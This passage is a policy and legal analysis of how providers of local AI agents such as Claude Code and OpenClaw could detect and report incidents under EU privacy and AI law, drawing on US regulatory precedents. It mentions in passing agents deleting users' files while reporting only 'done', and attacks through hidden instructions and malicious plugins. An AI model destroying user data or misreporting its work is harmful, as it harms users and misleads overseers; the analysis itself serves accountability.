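Two companies might sell similar high-risk agents and each have ten serious incidents in a year. The first receives its customers' logs, and it discovers and reports eight of the incidents. The second leaves all logs on customers' computers, and it learns of and reports only two. The first has to store more data, meet more deadlines and explain why its product seems four times as dangerous. If authorities treat the number of reports as a measure of safety, the first company might reconsider collecting logs at all.

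The Act addresses this in several ways. Article 72 makes active monitoring a separate duty, so the second company could break the law even if it met every reporting deadline. Article 12 bars it from selling an agent that can't log, and business customers must tell it about serious incidents. Under Article 85, anyone who thinks a company has breached the Act can complain to an authority. For models with systemic risk, signatories to the Code are expected to search public sources, so a company can't excuse missing the clinic's post just by saying it never reads forums.

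The reporting duty is easier to enforce than the monitoring duty, however. If Anthropic read the post on 4 March and reported in April, the AI Office could prove the delay from the dates. If nobody at Anthropic read it, the AI Office would have to show that the company's monitoring was inadequate, and neither the Act nor the Code specifies how many forums a company must watch or how much traffic it must check. Claude Code's email leak illustrates the difficulty, since the warnings were in the product's public tracker for months before the team, by its own account, learned of them.

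After hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, Commission officials said in July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Omnibus gives the AI Office stronger powers over the products it supervises. It can inspect business premises and order a company to retain data, with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company resists certain measures. These powers help only if the company has evidence to retain. The AI Office's exclusive authority doesn't extend to an independent customer such as the clinic, whose disk may hold the only log.

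One remedy would be to start the reporting period when a provider should have known about an incident. Providers would no longer benefit from not knowing, but the rule would also push them to collect everything in case a regulator later decided that they should have noticed. On private computers, this would have the same drawbacks as continuous uploading, and privacy law limits how much providers could collect.

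A narrower rule would work better. It could require providers of local agents to offer an incident button that sends the relevant part of the log with the user's consent, and to have someone read the reports within a fixed number of days. The provider would count as aware of an incident when that period ends. Claude Code's `/feedback` command already does the first part. Authorities could also require providers to publish how they look for incidents and how many they find, so that the company with eight reports doesn't automatically look worse than the one with two.

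## Privacy law and the collection of data from users' machines

To learn about accidents such as the loss of the 340 receipts, a provider would need data from the user's computer. Two EU laws restrict how it can collect and use that data. The ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on confidential communications, applies when a company reads something on the device. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what the company then does with any personal data it obtains.

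### The rule on access to a device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive is best known as the cookie rule. The text quoted in Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice and consent* allows a company to store information on a user's device, or access information already there, only if the user has consented after receiving clear information. It makes exceptions for access that serves only to transmit a communication and access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user explicitly requested.

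The rule also covers information that isn't personal, regardless of who put it on the device, according to JD Supra's *A cookie is not just a cookie*, which summarises draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the EU's data protection authorities. An error code with no name attached is therefore covered. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* finds the Board's interpretation of "storage", "information" and "access" very wide, and the revised guidelines of October 2024 changed little. Under those guidelines, a company also gains access when its software produces data on the device and sends it to a server, which is how telemetry works.

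Model traffic mostly fits the second exception, because Claude can't correct a file unless Claude Code sends it. Telemetry fits much less well. The agent still works when a user turns telemetry off, which suggests the telemetry isn't strictly necessary.

Consent has the same meaning as in the GDPR, so it must be free, specific and informed, and the user must actively give it. The EU's Court of Justice held in Planet49 (2019) that a pre-ticked box isn't enough. Claude Code and Codex both send some metrics unless the user opts out. That default is hard to reconcile with Article 5(3) unless the companies obtain consent in some other way or can show that the metrics are strictly necessary. No regulator seems to have ruled on either product, though, and the Board's guidelines don't bind the courts. The record of coding agents that Windows 11 appears to collect raises the same question.

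### What the GDPR adds

A company needs a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent. Another is a legitimate interest, such as fixing faults, that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. A legitimate interest may justify analysing a crash report, but Article 5(3) still requires consent to read the report from the device.

The company must also decide in advance what the data is for and not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. For example, Anthropic says it can't train its models on the transcripts that Claude Code users share after a satisfaction survey. Transcripts sent through `/feedback` have a broader purpose, which is to improve Anthropic's products and services.

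Data minimisation means collecting only what the purpose requires. If Anthropic wants to know how often the shell tool fails, it needs a count of failures, not the names of the files involved. Anthropic must also delete or anonymise personal data once it no longer needs the data for that purpose.

### Crash reports, full logs and incident alerts

Suppose Claude Code crashes while reading `/home/maria/divorce/letter.docx`. A crash report with only the program's version and the line of code that failed would reveal almost nothing about Maria, but adding the file path would reveal her name and something about her marriage. A copy of the program's memory might contain the letter itself. The company could remove file paths before the report leaves her device and ask "Send this report?" after the crash. This would probably satisfy both laws and still give engineers most of what they need.

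A full action log is much harder to justify. It contains prompts, commands and whatever the agent read, and most days pass without an incident. The possibility of one is a weak reason to collect that much material continuously when the user could keep the log and share a single session later. Claude Code's opt-in survey already collects single transcripts this way. An employer that chooses central logging as part of a product has a stronger case, but still has to justify what it collects about its staff.

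An automatic incident alert could contain very little data. The agent program might detect that a command had deleted more than 100 files outside the working folder, and send Anthropic only the type of event, the program's version and the date. Under the current rule this would probably need consent too, because the user asked the agent to tidy photos and didn't ask it to send Anthropic a report. The program could ask for consent once, during setup.

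The AI Act doesn't remove this problem for high-risk agents. The Act's requirement that sellers monitor their products after sale may give them a legal basis under the GDPR for collecting data, but Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive has no general exception for a company's own legal duties. A seller could instead ask customers to send the data, which the AI Act also allows.

### Other people on the same computer

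A user can consent to the collection of their own data but not of other people's data on the same machine. If the freelance accountant agrees to upload full logs, the provider also receives information about clients who have never heard of the agent. The provider needs a separate legal basis for using the clients' data, and stricter rules apply if a client's letter mentions an illness.

The accountant also has duties under the GDPR. Its exemption for household activity covers someone organising family photos but not an accountant handling client files. An accountant who has a company process those files on their behalf needs a contract with that company containing specific data protection terms. AI services usually include such a contract in their business plans but generally not in their consumer plans.

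Losing the files can be a data breach, because the GDPR's definition includes accidental destruction. If the agent deleted client records, the accountant would have 72 hours after becoming aware of the loss to notify the data protection authority, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk. A complete backup might remove that risk. The duty to notify falls on the accountant, who may know much less than Anthropic about what the script did.

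Nannini and colleagues list the GDPR among the laws triggered by accounting agents, because those agents handle employee and supplier data, but not among the laws triggered by coding agents. Their account of coding agents is too narrow to describe how people use Claude Code, which can read any document in a folder and has leaked users' email addresses.

### Logs that monitor employees

An agent's log is also a record of an employee's day. The times of the prompts show when someone started work and how long they paused, and the prompts may show what the person didn't know how to do. An employer that collects the log to investigate deleted files may be tempted to use it in a performance review.

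Employees can rarely consent freely, since they may lose their manager's goodwill or their job if they refuse. Employers therefore usually have to rely on a legitimate interest and keep the monitoring proportionate. It also isn't obvious whose consent counts under Article 5(3) on a work computer, because the article refers to the "subscriber or user" and the employer may be the subscriber.

In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. It found that the Romanian courts hadn't properly checked whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In December 2024, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for using software that took screenshots of employees' computers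 and counted pauses in typing and mouse movement as inactivity. An employer that collects agent logs should therefore tell staff exactly what it records, restrict access to people investigating incidents, and keep the logs out of performance reviews.

Employees can use the GDPR to find out what data an employer holds about them, but reforms proposed by the European Commission may weaken this right. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal would reduce workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work.

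### Where the EU reforms stand

The AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026, but the part on data protection is still a proposal. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the rule on personal data stored on devices into the GDPR. Consent would have remained the main condition for access, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

The member states took a different approach. On 21 October 2026, their ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the rule in the ePrivacy Directive and lists six purposes that don't need consent (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the conditions for each purpose. Two of the purposes matter most for agent programs.

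| Collection | Consent under the current rule | Under the member states' text |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of users and features used | Probably needed | Possibly not, if the company measures only its own service and keeps the results anonymous and aggregated |
| Crash report | Probably needed | Still needed unless the crash concerns the security of the service or device |
| Full action log | Needed, unless the customer requested a service that requires it | The same |
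| Alert about an attack on the agent | Probably needed | Possibly not, under the security exemption |
| Alert about a mistaken deletion | Probably needed | Unclear, because a mistake may not be a security problem |

Under the last two rows, an agent program could report a stranger's hidden instructions without asking the user, but might need consent to report that the model had deleted the wrong folder by itself. A company could avoid this inconsistency by asking for consent to both kinds of report.

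The member states would also require companies to report a data breach only if it is likely to create a high risk, and would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The accountant might then not have to report the loss of a few routine invoices.

None of this is law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' text, and that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations can start only after Parliament votes, and its members have already proposed more than 1,000 amendments. If the device rule stays in a directive, member states would then have 24 months to write it into national law. Companies should plan on the present rule applying until at least 2029.

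### Windows 10 and Office

Regulators have already dealt with software that reported too much from customers' machines. In July 2016 the CNIL gave Microsoft three months to change Windows 10. The system's telemetry included which apps people had installed and how long they spent in each, which the CNIL considered more than Microsoft needed to run the service. Windows also turned on an advertising identifier by default. By June 2017 Microsoft had cut the data collected at the lowest telemetry setting, "basic", by almost half and made users choose whether to have the identifier, so the CNIL closed the case. Windows continued to work after the cut, which suggests that the "basic" setting had been collecting more than the system needed.

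The Dutch data protection authority focused on what users understood. In October 2017 it concluded that Microsoft was breaking the law through Windows 10 Home and Pro, which ran on more than four million devices in the Netherlands. At the default "full" setting, Microsoft could collect details of which apps people used and which websites they visited in its Edge browser. It described this data only in general terms with a few examples, so people who left the setting unchanged hadn't validly consented. Microsoft changed its setup screens and explanations in 2018. When the authority checked again, it found real improvements but also found that Microsoft was remotely collecting other data. It referred the matter to Ireland's regulator in 2019. An assessment of software that updates itself can be out of date within months, and local agents change faster than Windows did.

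The Dutch government put pressure on Microsoft as a customer, with Office on about 300,000 workstations in 2018. That year its Ministry of Justice and Security commissioned an assessment of Office from the consultancy Privacy Company, which found that the software could send Microsoft up to 25,000 types of event and that 20 to 30 engineering teams worked with the data. Some events included content, such as the subject line of an email or a sentence the user had run through the translation tool. Microsoft hadn't published a full description of the data, and administrators had no setting to turn the collection off.

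In 2019 Microsoft documented the events, released a tool for viewing them and let administrators reduce them. It also accepted contract terms that limited what it could use the government's data for and ruled out advertising and profiling. A follow-up assessment found that these measures had dealt with the high risks in the desktop programs, but not in the mobile apps or Office Online. Of these changes, the viewing tool would be the easiest for agent companies to copy. If Claude Code showed each metric before sending it, users wouldn't have to trust a general description.

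### Sears and Avast

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 5(3). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2009 it brought a case against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers $10 to install software that would track their "online browsing". The software also recorded the contents of shopping baskets, online bank statements, prescription records and details of web-based emails. Sears had disclosed this, but only at about the 75th line of a long licence agreement. The FTC ordered Sears to destroy the data and stop collecting data through the installed software. For any future tracking software, Sears had to describe the collection prominently, outside the licence agreement, and obtain express consent.

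Sears paid people who agreed to its terms, but the FTC still considered the disclosure inadequate. An agent company would face a similar objection if it promised to collect "diagnostic data" and then uploaded the contents of files.

Avast makes antivirus software, which people install to protect their privacy and security. From 2014 to 2020 its subsidiary Jumpshot sold browsing data collected through Avast's products to more than 100 companies. Avast said it had removed identifying information, but according to the FTC, the data included a unique identifier for each browser, so buyers could follow one person's visits over time. The FTC's 2024 settlement required Avast to pay $16.5 million, delete the data it had transferred to Jumpshot and any products derived from that data, and stop selling browsing data from Avast-branded products for advertising. The same year, the Czech data protection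 authority fined Avast 351 million koruna (about €14 million) under the GDPR.

The Avast case best shows the risk of broad security exemptions. Antivirus software has good reasons to inspect web addresses, and so does an agent program that checks for prompt injection. A rule that lets a company read data for security should therefore forbid it from using the data for anything else.

### Groups that are too small to report

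A company can sometimes learn what it needs without looking at any one person, for example by grouping similar cases and reporting only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic Insights, Anthropic's system for studying conversations with Claude, works this way. Claude answers a researcher's questions about each conversation, and the system groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside organisations, including the AI evaluator METR, each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations.

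The minimum group size that protects people's privacy also hides rare events. Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts, and ten users out of a million lose files because a script followed a shortcut. If the system groups those ten cases separately, it drops the group. If it groups them with 40,000 other requests to delete duplicates, it reports a large group of people tidying their files. Either way, the researcher doesn't learn about the losses. Anthropic acknowledges in its study of agent autonomy that tasks only a few customers carry out "will not surface".

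Lowering the minimum to five would keep the group, but a description of something that happened to five people could identify one of them. A more specific question, such as whether the user complained about missing files, would also help, but someone has to think of it first, and the number of complaints still has to exceed the minimum.

### Randomised answers

Another method adds random errors to answers before they leave the computer. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each agent program could report whether its user had an incident that month, with a fixed chance of giving the wrong answer. The company can't tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but it knows the chance of error and can correct the total for it.

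The privacy parameter, written ε, sets how often they lie. The probability of a true answer is

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With ε = 1, p is about 0.731, so roughly 27% of answers are false. Now take a million users, ten of whom have had an incident. About seven of the ten answer "yes", but so do about 269,000 of the others. If Y is the number of "yes" answers and N the number of users, the company estimates the true number of incidents as

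(Y − N(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

This gives ten on average, but in any one month the number of "yes" answers varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(N × p × (1 − p)), or about 443. Dividing by 2p − 1 (0.462) gives a standard deviation of about 960 reports in the estimate. An estimate of −700 or 900 would be unsurprising, so the company couldn't distinguish ten incidents from none.

More users would hardly help. At the same rate of one incident per 100,000 people, the company would need about 37 billion users before the number of incidents reached twice the standard deviation. Weaker privacy does reduce the error, but not by enough until the protection has almost disappeared:

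| Privacy parameter ε | Chance that an answer is true | Standard deviation with a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 960 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 138 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 18 |

The method works well for common events. If 50,000 of the million users had turned off approvals, an error of 960 would be less than 2% of that count. If the count rose to 60,000 after an update, the company would notice. But asking every month gradually weakens the protection, because repeated answers from the same user let the company average out the false answers.

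The errors shrink if the company collects true answers and adds noise only to the total it publishes. With ε = 1, the noise in a common version of this method has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so ten incidents might appear as nine or twelve. But users have to trust the company with their true answers. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, can reduce the need for trust by letting a server add up encrypted answers without reading each one.

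Even a perfect total includes only the problems that the program detects. In the photo session, Claude Code received only "done", so its truthful answer to whether something went wrong would have been "no".

| Question | What it takes to answer it |
|---|---|
| What share of users turn off approvals? | Randomised answers |
| Did an update make a common crash more frequent? | Randomised answers |
| Did about ten users lose files in the same way? | An accurate total, if their programs detected the losses |
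| Which command deleted these receipts? | The user's own log, and sometimes a backup |
| Which users should the company warn? | A record linked to each user, or a notice sent to everyone |

### How much companies should collect

The main argument for more monitoring comes from Anthropic, which says that tests before release can't show how people will actually use an agent, and that its own findings were possible only because it built systems to collect the data. It wants developers to invest in monitoring after release, using methods that protect privacy. The software industry group BSA wants fewer legal restrictions. It argues that companies should be able to use any of the GDPR's legal bases to access devices, and that low-risk work such as detecting fraud shouldn't require consent. Chinese draft guidelines from March 2026 go further for businesses, asking them to log and review all agent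 activity, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026).

Digital rights groups answer that easier access creates its own risks. EDRi (2026), a European network of such groups, defends the existing rule because it protects the device at the moment of access, before anyone has to decide whether the data is personal. EDRi also objects that the Commission's proposal would split the rules on device access between the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR, making the law less certain. Check My Ads (2026), which campaigns against abuses in online advertising, warned the member states that broad exemptions would endanger cybersecurity as well as privacy. Data protection authorities take a middle position. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* welcomes a limited set of extra exemptions, while the UK's regulator has warned that agents may process data for excessive or unclear purposes.

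Anthropic is right that companies need to study agents after release, and the arithmetic shows that anonymous statistics will miss rare accidents. But that doesn't mean companies should collect everyone's logs. Anthropic already had many of the web requests that leaked users' email addresses and didn't recognise the problem. A better approach is for the agent program to check the user's machine for signs of damage, such as a mass deletion outside the working folder, and then ask whether to send that session. This needs the user's consent, but people who have just learned that their files are missing have a good reason to give it.

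## How regulators have treated unsafe software on customers' machines

US regulators have several times made companies fix software that was already running on customers' computers, routers or cars. Often the company knew little about the individual machines, and an outsider found the fault. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handled three of these as consumer protection cases. All three settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations.

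### Sony BMG's copy protection

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG shipped more than 12 million CDs with software meant to limit copying, and about 7 million of them sold, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles CD Rootkit Charges* (2007). Playing one of these CDs on a Windows computer installed the software. One version, XCP, hid every file whose name began with `$sys$`, so malicious programs could hide from security software by using that prefix. Another, MediaMax 5.0, had a flaw that could let someone with a limited account take full control of the computer.

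According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007), the media player on many of the CDs reported to Sony BMG which artists people listened to, and it fetched related advertisements. This data did not show whether anyone was exploiting the flaws. Mark Russinovich, an expert on Windows security, publicly disclosed XCP in October 2005.

Under the 2007 settlement, Sony BMG had to get on-screen consent before installing such software, stop hiding it, and give people a reasonable way to remove it. For two years it had to offer free removal tools and patches. It also had to pay customers up to $150 for damage they had caused while trying to remove XCP without a proper tool. Because shops don't usually record who buys a CD, the company published a notice on its website and bought search-engine keywords so that people looking for help would find the warning.

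The FTC applied its test for unfair practices, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Sony BMG's customers couldn't avoid the harm because they didn't know the software existed. Someone who lost files to a local agent running on its default settings could make a similar argument. That argument would be much weaker for a Claude Code user who had read and accepted the warning about `bypassPermissions`.

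### Lenovo's preinstalled advertising

From August 2014, Lenovo sold hundreds of thousands of laptops with VisualDiscovery, an advertising program made by Superfish. To insert advertisements into encrypted web pages, the program placed itself between the browser and the website. It replaced the site's digital certificate, which proves the site's identity, with one of its own. Every laptop used the same weak password for this, so an attacker who cracked it once could intercept other owners' traffic, including online banking. The program also failed to check the original certificates properly, so browsers could no longer warn people about fake websites.

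Superfish's servers received the user's internet address and the sites they visited. But Lenovo could have found the flaws without any customer data by examining the program before selling any laptops. The FTC (2017) alleged that Lenovo had failed to assess the risks of the third-party software it preinstalled. The settlement requires Lenovo to get consent before preinstalling this kind of software, and to run a security programme with outside audits for preinstalled software for 20 years.

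EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Lenovo Over Adware* (2018) criticised the settlement for imposing no fine and letting Lenovo continue to preinstall adware. Next TV's *Lenovo Settles FTC Pop-Up Ad Software Complaint* explains that the FTC had no power to fine the company for a first offence, though it could seek penalties if Lenovo broke the agreement. State attorneys general sought penalties in a separate settlement.

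A company that ships an agent with third-party tools already connected is in much the same position as Lenovo, since it chose the tools and can test them before release. The comparison is weaker when an OpenClaw user adds a plugin from ClawHub, because the user chose the plugin.

### ASUS routers

ASUS set "admin" as both the username and password on all its home routers and let customers keep that login. Customers could plug a hard drive into the router and use ASUS services to reach their files over the internet. The default privacy settings for one service, AiDisk, opened the drive to anyone online without explaining this. A flaw in another service let attackers skip the login screen by typing a particular web address.

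In February 2014, attackers gained access to more than 12,900 ASUS customers' drives. ASUS couldn't observe what happened on each drive, but WilmerHale's *FTC Settles with Computer Hardware Provider Over Allegedly Flawed Router* notes the FTC's allegation that people had repeatedly told the company about the router's flaws. ASUS was often slow to fix them and didn't tell customers about the fixes. The router's update tool also often reported that the software was up to date when a newer version with critical security fixes was available.

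The 2016 settlement required ASUS to run a security programme with independent audits for 20 years. ASUS also had to notify customers about updates and other ways to protect themselves, and let them register for direct warnings by email, text message or push notification. The FTC prohibited the company from misleading customers about security, including about whether their software was up to date.

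The FTC's case against ASUS is relevant to OpenClaw, whose sandbox is off by default. However, the complaint also relied on ASUS's advertised promise to protect computers from "any unauthorized access, hacking, and virus attacks". A supplier that is honest about a weak default would have a good defense against a charge of deception, but it could still face a charge of unfairness if ordinary users couldn't understand the risk.

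### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a widely used endpoint security program. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows computers a file with new detection rules. The rules referred to 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing value, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had already affected 8.5 million computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand because the computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction.

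CrowdStrike had far more information about its customers' machines than Sony BMG or ASUS had about theirs. Six days after the crash, it could report that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online. But this information was useful mainly for measuring the recovery. The company had sent the file to everyone at once. Testing it on a few computers first would probably have revealed the fault.

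CrowdStrike then began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Agent companies could easily do the same, and have an extra reason to, because a hosted model can change without any download to the user's machine. The US Department of Transportation investigated Delta Air Lines, a CrowdStrike customer, over its handling of the disruption. It has since closed the investigation, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

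Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024 over a computer outage that led the airline to cancel 7,000 flights. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claim that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge noted Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have detected the error. The ruling didn't decide whether CrowdStrike was liable.

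The arguments about authorised access and damages in the case could matter for local agents. Delta also claims computer trespass, and CrowdStrike replies that its contract authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. The court found Delta's allegations of unauthorised access sufficient for the claim to continue. A user who agrees to automatic updates may therefore not have agreed to every change a company makes through them. CrowdStrike also argues that the contract limits the damages Delta can recover, whereas Delta claims losses of more than $500 million, as AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports.

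Other claims have been less successful or are still open. A federal court in Texas dismissed a class action by airline passengers because US law bars state-law claims related to airline services. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists several shareholder suits that courts have paused until a related case ends. In July 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) reported that United Airlines' insurer had asked a court to rule that it owed nothing for the airline's losses.

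### The Tesla Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot includes Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane but relies on the driver to stay attentive. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The stated defect was that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it.

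Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall and carried it out by sending the cars a software update. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks when a driver turned on Autosteer away from motorways. It could also suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA treated the lack of effective controls as Tesla's responsibility, even though the company had told drivers to stay attentive. NHTSA's investigation, which closed in April 2024, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't be enough for an agent company to tell users to read each command before approving it if the company knows they don't. A regulator could, for example, require a working sandbox before the program offers a mode without approvals.

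The remedy may not have been enough. Also in April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation because cars with the update had continued to crash. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Local agents would have the same problem if a company responded to an accident by adding a safer mode that users could ignore.

Tesla also couldn't count all the crashes that its update to two million cars was supposed to prevent. NHTSA found that the company mainly received crash data when an airbag or similar device had fired, and only if the car's antenna still worked and had a signal. Airbags deploy in about 18% of police-reported crashes in the US.

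### The US crash-reporting order

In 2021, NHTSA first ordered carmakers to report crashes involving automated driving. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and is due to last until April 2028. It applies to named companies, of which there were 106 in May 2026. It covers crashes on public roads where a driver-assistance or automated driving system was in use at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Driver assistance here means a system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. An automated driving system does all the driving in at least some conditions.

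| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, someone taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

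The earlier version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA relaxed this deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't begin its follow-up until several days later, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. A company that doesn't report properly can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

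The deadline starts when the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice includes information from any source, such as a customer, a lawsuit or a news report, even if the company hasn't verified it. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and the company can correct them later.

The same definition would settle much of the uncertainty about reporting by AI companies in the EU. In the clinic example, the reporting period would start when the Anthropic employee read the forum post, whether or not the clinic had sent its transcript. NHTSA's deadline would also be ten days earlier than the one in the EU's Code of Practice.

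### Why better telemetry leads to more reports

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Systems that do all the driving usually record a lot of data, but cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners and differ greatly in what they can transmit. A carmaker whose cars transmit little might hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner might not mention that driver assistance was on.

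In NHTSA's first published figures, from June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. That number reflected Tesla's connected cars and the popularity of Autopilot as well as any difference in safety. NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have or how far people drive them, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Comparing the two imaginary agent companies, one of which collects its customers' logs, raises the same problem.

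Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the first from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but hadn't designed the data collection programme to transmit crash data.

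Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any company that is technically able to monitor its cars to identify and report incidents. NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged, including the definition of notice. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) points out that the definition already covers every source of information, not only telemetry. This doesn't answer the objection, because Ford had no information from any source until someone posted about the crash. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and can reconsider the question then.

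Consumer Reports' proposal seems right for cars. An airbag deployment is a clear sign of a crash, and reporting it need not reveal much about the driver's life. Agents have no equally clear sign of harm, because a program can't always tell whether 340 deleted files were duplicates or receipts the user needed. A similar duty for agent companies would have to name a few events that a program can recognise, such as a mass deletion outside the working folder, or companies would have to collect everything and guess which events were harmful.

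NHTSA also rejected several additions to the order that people have proposed for agents. It declined to require reports of near misses because they would create extra work for companies. It considered independent verification and cryptographic audit records unnecessary or outside the scope of an incident-reporting scheme. NHTSA can manage without these additions partly because a serious crash usually leaves a damaged car, a police report and witnesses, whereas the log may be the only evidence of an agent's mistake.

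### Warnings about OpenClaw

On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned people and organisations not to use OpenClaw and similar agents on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. Its concerns included malicious plugins and hidden instructions that could let an attacker take over accounts or steal information. In the authority's view, users and developers remain responsible even though the code is open source.

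This is easiest to apply to users. The freelance accountant who chooses to let OpenClaw read client files has duties under the GDPR, whoever wrote the program. Developers' responsibility is harder to define. A volunteer who fixes a spelling mistake in the code has no say in how the accountant uses it, but the people who set the default permissions affect every new user. The GDPR places most of its duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which an open-source developer often doesn't do. The warning therefore works better as advice to users than as a basis for an order against the project.

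China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had issued its own warning a week earlier. It found that some OpenClaw installations were at high risk because of default or badly chosen settings, and told organisations to check whether their agents were reachable from the internet and what permissions they had. In March, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had told government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Around the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi proposed subsidies for businesses that build on it.

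The Dutch and Chinese authorities directed their advice mainly at the people and organisations running OpenClaw. The FTC could tell ASUS to fix its routers, but a warning about OpenClaw leaves each user to find and change the right settings. The Chinese workplace restrictions are stricter and easier to enforce, since an employer can check its own computers, but they don't protect anyone who runs OpenClaw at home.

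### What regulators could order for agents

Several of these remedies would work for local agents without giving the provider more access to users' machines. Safe defaults, truthful notices about updates, proper removal tools and testing before release all depend on what the company does with its own product. The Sony BMG and ASUS settlements also gave customers ways to learn about a fault without the company having to identify them all.

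Deciding what counts as a fault is harder with agents. XCP behaved the same way on every computer, so one researcher could demonstrate the problem, and the CrowdStrike file crashed Windows predictably. An agent's behaviour depends on each user's instructions, files and tools, and the same request can produce a harmless script one day and a destructive one the next. A regulator that got an agent to repeat a mistake, such as losing a folder, wouldn't know how often it happens, and a company that failed to reproduce the mistake couldn't rule it out.

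The Tesla recall offers a way around this, because NHTSA didn't have to find the same faulty line of code behind every crash. It looked at a pattern of accidents, concluded that people predictably misused the system, and pressed for better controls. A regulator could similarly examine how often agents delete files outside the folder they were working in, then require a sandbox or automatic backups. But NHTSA had thousands of crash reports and a law on vehicle defects, whereas few such reports exist for agents and regulators' legal powers vary by country. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act will let authorities require corrective action for insecure products.

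A regulator also needs someone who is able to carry out the order.

| Measure | Anthropic, for Claude Code | OpenClaw Foundation | Developer of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the default settings safer | Can do so in an update | Can do so in the next version, but not in other people's modified copies | Doesn't control the agent program |
| Warn users | Can show a notice in the program | Can publish a notice and add one to new versions | Can only make a public announcement |
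| Stop a dangerous version from running | Can refuse its requests to Anthropic's servers, unless it disguises itself | Can withdraw the download but not installed copies | Can't withdraw copies that people already have |

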